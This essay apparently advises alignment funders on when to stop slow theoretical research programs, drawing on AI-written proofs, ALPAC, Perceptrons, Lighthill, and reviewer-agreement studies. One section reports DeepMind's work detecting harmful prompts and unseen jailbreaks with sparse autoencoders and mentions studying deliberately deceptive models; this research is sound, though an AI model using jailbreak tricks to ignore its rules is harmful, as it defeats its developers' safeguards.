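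On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof that computing the permanent of a matrix using only addition and multiplication takes more steps than any polynomial in the matrix's size. OpenAI released another proof later that day (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. The founders of Geometric Complexity Theory had chosen this problem, but a rival approach overtook their program, and counting the program's years without results would not have predicted when that would happen.

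The program may still have a purpose, since P versus NP is still open. Fortnow could not say what the proof means for the program's future, and thinks P versus NP is still far out of reach for people and machines. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, disagrees. Two days after the proofs, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof that P differs from NP felt close for the first time.

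Aaronson also noticed that AI was answering old questions outright, without the "drip-drip-drip of clues" that used to come first. Specialists could follow Hamilton's work on the Poincaré conjecture because they could see the remaining obstacle shrink. If the next theorem comes from an AI system in an afternoon, people will have fewer partial results for judging a program's progress.

Aaronson expects that mathematicians may need years to understand some of the new solutions. Whether this matters to an alignment program depends on its goal. A developer who wants a guarantee can use a proof that nobody understands, as long as a computer has checked it and people understand the statement. MIRI wanted to become less confused about agents, and an unreadable proof does little to reduce that confusion. The delay may be short, though. Bill Gasarch complains in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math,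 the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that even experts found the October papers hard to read, but adds that Fortnow got a better-written version of one proof by asking Claude.

### Whether definitions have become cheaper too

All the problems in these releases had precise statements before the AI systems started working on them. In alignment, finding a precise statement often takes most of the effort. The theorem in the off-switch game takes one line to prove, and it was interesting because of the choice of game. Kwa's team at MIRI spent most of a year looking for a precise problem, and ARC still can't define "mechanistic" exactly.

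In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis describes the same thing in pure mathematics. His second-best theorem was easy to state and prove once the right definitions were in place. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and finding a framework in which to express it. One of those definitions later helped him solve a well-known conjecture. He complains that mathematicians give almost all the credit for such work to the theorem.

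How much AI speeds up a program depends on how much of its members' time goes into proofs. Suppose a milestone takes five years, one for the definitions and four for the proof. If AI makes the proof almost instant, *r* rises from 0.2 to 1, and the chance of a milestone within two years rises from 0.09 to 0.23. But if the definitions take four of the five years, *r* rises only to 0.25 and the chance only to 0.11. By this calculation, AI should help most with agendas that already have exact conjectures, such as Kosoy's work on learning bounds and ARC's on random networks, and least with the five-and-ten problem, where nobody knows how to state a correct theorem.

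Some evidence suggests that AI can contribute ideas as well as proofs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes five mathematicians who wanted large values of a quantity connected with reorderings of a deck of cards. They had a colleague at Google DeepMind run AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and improves programs, on the problem overnight. When the number of cards was a power of two, its program shrank to about five lines. The mathematicians themselves studied those lines, recognized that the reorderings formed high-dimensional cubes, and saw why this mattered. Specialists had missed the structure for fifty years.

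A bolder case in the October release is Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether some algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, the problem had stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions. OpenAI's model found an argument that doesn't need such a definition. This changed the approach, but the question was fixed in advance.

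Reports from agent foundations are less encouraging, but also older. Earlier in 2026, one researcher said that a colleague gave problems to language models about once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and sometimes combined a few into a proof, but on anything new they nearly always produced relevant-sounding nonsense. The two were still testing the next generation of models at the time, and the discussion came before the autumn's results in mathematics.

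*Three types of automated alignment work*, which Cotton-Barratt (2026) wrote for the research organization Forethought in November, gives a reason to expect the gap to last. It separates empirical alignment research (designing and running experiments) from conceptual research (working out what researchers should aim for and how to measure it). Conceptual work is harder to automate because nothing reliably signals progress. A developer can train a model on whether Lean accepts its proofs, but no program can check whether a definition of "agent" is a good one. Even for theorems, Gasarch points out, Lean may confirm a statement slightly different from the one people had in mind.

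Asking several models to criticize a definition is only a partial substitute. The mathematician Najib Idrissi does this with proofs and finds that the objections save time. But he warns in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that different models' errors are not independent, so their agreement doesn't settle whether an argument is right.

Proofs now take far less work, and definitions probably somewhat less. Cotton-Barratt argues that abundant automated experiments would make it more valuable to specify what they should measure. People who are good at choosing definitions may therefore be more valuable now, even if their programs stay slow. Cotton-Barratt also thinks that anyone who automated conceptual research well would be most of the way to solving alignment. If someone does this before the deadline, today's theorists will have mattered mainly for the questions and standards they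 left.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that an unsound program never reaches a milestone. In practice, its members can choose easy ones, especially when proofs take little effort to produce. Suppose an unsound program reaches milestones at half the rate of a sound one, 0.1 a year against 0.2. Five years without a milestone then lower the probability that the program is sound from 0.5 to 0.38, instead of 0.27. A milestone raises it from 0.5 to only 0.67, instead of to 1 as in the original model. If both kinds of program reach milestones equally often, neither reaching one nor failing to is evidence about whether the program is sound. A funder should therefore prefer milestones that are hard for an unsound program to reach, such as explaining a fault in a real AI system, over a promised number of theorems.

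The rate is a guess, and funders should say how unsure they are of it. A funder who starts with an even chance that the program is sound, and thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.2, will still put the probability that it is sound at 0.27 after ten years without a milestone. But more than four fifths of that probability comes from the case where *r* is 0.05, so the chance of a milestone in the next two years is under 4 percent. The rate can also fall over time if researchers solve the easy problems first, or rise if they gradually overcome a single obstacle.

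Partial results have value that the model leaves out. Hamilton's proof for one class of spaces was valuable whether or not anyone proved the general case, and logical induction answered an old question without giving MIRI a theory of choice. A funder can allow for this by setting smaller milestones that should come more often, and can then also learn sooner from a lack of results. But small milestones are easier to game.

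In the model, a funder who stops never starts again, because only further work on the program can change the estimate. Real funders also learn from events elsewhere, such as the AI-written proofs of 2026. A group that gave up on a well-stated conjecture because the proof was too hard could try again with AI for a few thousand dollars. There is less reason to reopen a program that stopped because nobody could find the right definitions, at least until AI gets better at finding them.

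## How funders and researchers decide to stop, and how they get it wrong

Most funders decide when to stop by asking someone for a judgment or acting on one they have heard, rather than by calculation. Three such judgments from the 1960s and 1970s helped shrink large parts of AI research. All three were mostly right about the systems of their day, but readers applied them to work that their authors had assessed only by intuition or not at all.

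### ALPAC on machine translation

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that two members of the committee had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

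In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC judged the research by whether it would make translation better or cheaper, because the committee decided that the agencies were paying for that and not for basic science. Much of the report is therefore about human translators. The committee saw "no emergency in the field of translation". The agencies mainly wanted Russian scientific papers in English, and translators were plentiful. One government service had about 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

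The committee also had a study in which people who read Russian physics papers in unedited machine translation were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Editing the output helped, but after eight years of work on a project at Georgetown University, edited machine translation cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation. The committee printed samples from four systems, two of which translated a word in a list of plants as "onion/bow" because the Russian word has both meanings and the programs couldn't determine which one was meant.

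The committee unfairly compared the new translation samples with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which read better. The 1954 program could handle only a small set of chosen sentences, while the newer programs were translating text that nobody had prepared for them. Hutchins adds that two of the four newer programs were still prototypes. The researchers had moved to a much harder task, and the comparison made this look like a decline.

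After the 1966 ALPAC report, American government funding for machine translation largely stopped for about twenty years, though a project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. Funding had already been falling. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and three other university projects had ended by 1964. The committee had not wanted to end research on language. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, in a statement added because people feared the report would end that work too. But many scientists took the report to mean simply that machine translation was hopeless.

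Hutchins thinks ALPAC was right about the poor quality of machine translation, the value of computer aids for human translators and the need for basic research. But the committee mistakenly considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies. Demand was growing in Europe and Japan, where work continued. One of the four machine translation samples in ALPAC's report came from a company whose system was a forerunner of SYSTRAN, which the European Commission began using in 1976.

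### What "Perceptrons" proved

A perceptron is a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. Each of its fixed detectors takes input from part of an image. The machine multiplies each detector's output by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. The Open University quotes a *New York Times* article reporting that the US Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious.

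In the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT studied mathematically what these machines can compute. The best-known limitation concerns a task called "exclusive or", in which the machine should answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. Let the weights be *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. The machine needs

- 0 ≤ *t*, to answer no when both inputs are off
- *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*, to answer yes when only one is on
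- *a* + *b* ≤ *t*, to answer no when both are on

The middle line implies that *a* + *b* is more than 2*t*. Since *t* is not negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so *a* + *b* must be more than *t*, which contradicts the last line. No weights work, so no amount of training will help.

The book's theorems cover larger images. For example, a perceptron can determine whether the number of black dots is odd only if at least one of its detectors takes input from the whole image. If each detector can take input from only a fixed number of points, no perceptron can determine whether a figure is all in one piece for images of every size. These theorems apply to machines with a single layer of adjustable weights, and they are still true.

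A second layer solves "exclusive or". One unit turns on when at least one input is on, another turns on when both are, and a third turns on when the first unit is on and the second is off. Researchers knew in 1969 that networks with several layers could compute such functions, but had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert had not proved that nobody would find one. They wrote of "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called testing that judgment an important research problem.

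Many readers still concluded that the book had discredited neural networks in general. Sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this became the official interpretation because a rival approach, based on symbols and logic, was becoming established, and its supporters controlled more of the resources. Papert later described the rivalry in a fairy tale, reproduced in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. In it, he and Minsky are huntsmen sent to kill one of two sisters so that the other can keep the Defense Department's research money.

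The book's effect on funding is hard to isolate. People often credit it with ending the generous support for perceptrons, but the Open University notes that other AI research lost money too. Some groups had also moved to other work before 1969. The Stanford Research Institute team that built the robot Shakey had worked on trainable networks earlier in the decade.

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers to form useful internal representations. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems descend from such networks. The intuitive judgment proved wrong, though the theorems held up. A funder in 1969 had no particular reason to expect a training method soon, but could have asked, as in Hilbert's case, whether the premises of the proof covered the machines that people wanted to build. The premises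 did not cover them, and the book had already identified the question worth funding.

### Lighthill on artificial intelligence

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who specialized in fluid dynamics and had no background in AI, to assess AI research as a whole. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), he called the result a personal view, formed after two months of reading and talking to people in the field. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that Lighthill had charged the council for 39 days' work.

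Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of two of them, advanced automation and computer models of the brain and mind. The third was a "bridge" between them, which he called building robots, though it included general work on problem solving and language. He thought this work was worthwhile mainly if it helped the other two, and that it had failed to do so. He emphasized the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities a program must consider as its task grows. He wrote that programs succeeded only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about a narrow subject.

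This argument depended heavily on the classification. McCarthy, in a *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, objected that it left no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem solving in its own right. Anyone who judges basic research only by its contribution to neighboring fields is likely to find it disappointing. McCarthy also thought that AI had serious faults. He complained that researchers often showed off a program without explaining how it worked, and that some would work only on theories they could already express mathematically. Many plausible theories with good theorems, he wrote, had turned out to have little relevance to AI.

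The report was also less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as quite a strong indication of what the council expected him to find. At the time, Edinburgh researchers were pressing the council for an expensive American computer.

An introduction to the online edition of the Lighthill report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019), who was a young researcher at Edinburgh at the time, recalls drastic cuts in Britain and elsewhere. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a 1982 review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. That year, Lighthill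 maintained that his report had helped AI flourish at Edinburgh.

Several of Lighthill's judgments held up well. The expert systems of the 1980s did depend on detailed knowledge of narrow subjects, and nobody had built a general problem solver by 2000, where his forecasts ended. His view that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" held up less well, since banks were using neural networks to read checks by the late 1990s. He was discouraged that after twenty-five years of work chess programs had reached only the level of a good club player, but one beat the world champion in 1997. Much of the research on general search and planning methods, which later improved greatly, also belonged to the category he had dismissed.

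### Why people inside a program stop late

Outsiders can be too quick to stop a program because they lose little if they are wrong. People inside it can keep it going too long through what psychologists call "escalation of commitment", the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it.

Barry Staw found in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) that bad results led people to invest more, but mainly when they were responsible for the original choice. He had 240 business students play a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million of research money, while others were told that a previous executive had chosen. They all read that the chosen division had since done well or badly, then split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The average in each of the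 other three groups was under $10 million.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer found a similar effect of money already spent in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people to imagine running an airline and deciding whether to fund a plane invisible to radar, just as a competitor began selling a better one. When the project was 90 percent complete, 85 percent said they would spend the remaining money on it, but only 17 percent said they would spend the same sum when the project had not begun.

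These experiments involved imaginary money and took little time, so they don't show how large the effect is among scientists. Persistence is also sometimes sensible. Someone who chose a program may know more about it than a newcomer, and finishing a nearly complete proof takes less work than starting another. But in the airline experiment, the competitor's plane was better in every respect, so the company would have gained nothing by finishing the project.

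Besides pride, researchers can have a career reason to stay in a program they believe is failing. *Adaptability and the pivot penalty in science and technology* (Hill et al., 2025) analyzed millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work tended to have. This penalty had grown over five decades. Switching is probably hardest for researchers in specialized theory. Few employers need an expert on Löb's theorem, whereas an engineer who trains neural networks can use most of the same skills on the next project.

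A funder should therefore be careful about what it infers from experienced people staying. Their departure is more informative, because they lose something by leaving. This made the two former translation researchers on ALPAC useful witnesses, although people who have left a field also have a decision to justify.

### Why a few people should sometimes stay

Laudan's rule leaves open how researchers should divide themselves among programs. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that a scientific community may do better if some members work on the less promising method, because the tenth person on the best method adds much less than the first person on the second best.

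Suppose ten researchers can choose between two methods. Method A has a 0.6 chance of being workable, and method B has a 0.3 chance, independently of A. If a method is workable, each person working on it has a 0.5 chance of making it succeed. With *n* people, A therefore succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^*n*), and B with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5^*n*).

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one method succeeds |
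|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.70 |

If everyone chose the method more likely to succeed, all ten would work on A. Kitcher argued that less noble motives can produce a better division. Suppose each successful method earns one prize, split equally among the people working on it. With seven people on A and three on B, the average share is 0.085 on A and 0.088 on B, and nobody can gain by switching. The community then has a 0.70 chance of success, which is nearly the best available. A few stubborn people who overrate method B can have the same effect.

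The argument supports funding a small group rather than spending a program's full budget, and only if method B has a real chance of working. If that chance were 0.03 instead of 0.3, moving four people to B would leave the total at about 0.60. It must also be possible for one method to fail without the other. Two alignment agendas that both assume AI systems will reason by proof offer less protection than they appear to, because both fail if that assumption is false.

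A funder can agree that a program has stalled and still fund two or three people to work on it. Someone who stays after looking hard at the alternatives is more likely to be worth funding than someone who has nowhere else to go.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published an unusually detailed account of its decision to move away from a method it had invested heavily in. The method was experimental, which made it easier to test than a theory, but much of the team's procedure could apply to either.

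A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a few items in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, corresponds to a concept that a person can understand, so that they can interpret what the model is computing. But nobody has a list of the model's true concepts to check the latents against.

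Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore looked for a practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already be useful for something. They chose the task of recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. The training examples included some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules, and the final test used different ones. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as a request to put a harmful text in capital letters. The team expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on new jailbreaks, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

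The baseline was a linear probe, a much simpler method that multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds the results. On the new jailbreaks it scored over 0.999, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detectors that used a single latent were clearly worse. Those that used about twenty did well on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

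The team considered what could have made the test unfair. It had used the sparse autoencoder's latents to discover that only the harmless examples in its data contained questions, and correcting this flaw probably helped the linear probe as well. The researchers also became less sure that even a perfect sparse autoencoder should win at this task. They wrote that this result alone would not have made them change course, but other groups had found similar failures on other tasks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed that simpler tools could match the method's apparent success at finding flaws in data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they reported that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

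The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic research on sparse autoencoders, at least for a time, but kept them as a tool. It moved to other work, including comparing versions of a model and studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive. It said it might return to that research if someone made significant progress on the method's main problems, and suggested that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders.

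Later evidence has mostly supported the decision. There is no list of true concepts to check autoencoders against, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of them. But the method did not disappear, and Google DeepMind itself released a large new set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for outside researchers in December 2025.

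The strongest part of the procedure was testing sparse autoencoders against a serious competitor on a task that mattered even to people with no interest in sparse autoencoders. Counting latents or measuring how well the autoencoder reconstructed its input could have shown steady improvement for years. The weakest part was the condition for returning to the work, which has no number or date. A formal program can use this kind of test when its theorems are meant to explain or predict something in existing systems, as the assessor for Open Philanthropy proposed for MIRI's work. This is much harder when the theory is about agents that don't exist yet.

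### Writing the stopping conditions in advance

Staw's experiment suggests having someone other than the original decision-maker review the next grant. Another remedy is to decide beforehand what would count as failure. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Itamar Simonson and Staw (1992) found that people put less additional money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum result below which they would change course. People also put in less when told they would be judged by how carefully they decided rather than by the outcome.

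The evidence comes from simulated business decisions with clear numerical results. Slow theoretical work is harder to judge, because a sound program can easily miss its target dates. McCarthy lost a £250 bet that depended on computers playing much better chess by 1978, but the approach was working and beat the world champion nineteen years later. A stopping condition based on that bet would have ended a successful program, although a funder with a ten-year deadline would have been right to stop.

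Researchers may also promise theorems they already know how to prove, or they may find something more important than what they promised. Gödel was trying to prove that analysis was consistent when he found his incompleteness theorems, and a funder who paid only for the promised proof would have recorded a failure.

A better condition for theoretical work would accept several outcomes. It might require, within two years, a proof of the main conjecture, a counterexample, or a weaker theorem that still serves the original purpose. Someone outside the program should decide whether a weaker theorem qualifies, because members will be tempted to accept almost anything. The condition should also specify what happens if nobody meets it. Automatically halving the budget is harder to ignore than a promise to "reconsider", and does less harm than ending the program if the work turns out to be sound.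 The stopping formula can help set the date, but only if members are willing to estimate how often they expect results.

### Outside reviewers and how much they agree

Informed outsiders can notice problems that a program's members have stopped seeing. Near the end of Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI, an outside researcher raised objections that would have led Kwa to leave earlier if he had heard them sooner. But outside review can also go wrong. The ALPAC and Lighthill reviews suggest that a funder should let reviewers question the scope of the review, include people who understand the work but don't depend on it, and avoid hinting at the answer it wants.

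Reviewers also disagree a great deal. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 scientists score 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no closer than their scores for different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so they were probably close in quality, but funders often have to choose among good proposals.

In *TASTE*, a test of agreement in AI safety, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four people scored each set, discussed it in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing the preferences of the two pairs, which had held separate discussions. Estimated agreement was 53 percent before discussion and 68 percent for preferences that people held strongly afterward. Keeping only pairs of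 proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77 percent, on the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test.

The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' labels on 60 percent of those pairs, and most models were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). None matched Fable 5's score; two were near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra was below it. For now, a funder shouldn't let an AI model choose which program to end, although models may be useful for checking proofs or finding earlier work.

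The human figure measures whether experts agree, not whether they are right, and it covers only cases chosen because somebody had a strong opinion. Agreement is probably lower on borderline cases, where a funder most needs help. All the proposals were for empirical research, and theoretical proposals could be even harder to judge. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so a longer review might do better.

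Having reviewers discuss proposals after scoring them independently takes little effort and seems worth copying. Some of the disagreements in TASTE arose because one person had misread a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work, and a funder would want to know about those before averaging the scores.

Funders usually put more effort into choosing new projects than into reviewing old ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for its alignment grants. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and funded 60 after expert review. A similar process could be just as useful two years into a grant, when reviewers could compare the results with the original plan.

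### Staged grants and paid write-ups

A funder that is unsure can pay in stages, and one that decides to stop can reduce the money gradually. The best evidence for patient funding comes from biology. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants, tolerates early failure, and reduces funding over about two years if it doesn't renew a grant. These scientists produced highly cited papers much more often than similar scientists with ordinary government grants, which were shorter and tied to specific projects. They also produced more papers that attracted little attention. The study can't show how much of the benefit came from the gradual ending, because the institute offered all these terms together.

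Short funding stages can harm theoretical work. Researchers who must show results every year have a reason to choose problems that take a year, and applying for renewal takes up research time. Stages of two or three years would suit most formal programs better, with a small reserve in case a proof is nearly finished when a stage ends. If funders taper the money, the people with the best alternatives may leave first, and those who remain may spend the last year looking for work. A final payment guaranteed to researchers whether or not they find another job would reduce both problems, and would also make it easier for them to admit that a program is failing.

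The last part of that money can pay for a written account of what the researchers tried, which ideas failed and why, and exactly which conjectures they left open. Few people write such accounts without being paid. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 social science experiments and found that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null results. The DeepMind team didn't think its findings would make a good paper, so it published them as informal notes, which other researchers could then compare with their own findings.

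For formal work, a precise list of failed approaches and open conjectures has become more valuable, since another group can now easily give the conjectures to an AI system. The account is least reliable about why the program failed, which funders care about most, because the researchers writing it have reasons to blame bad luck or lack of time. An outside reviewer who interviews them and reads their notes could add a second opinion. If the work is too sensitive to publish, as MIRI thought its own was, the researchers can share the account with a few trusted outsiders instead.
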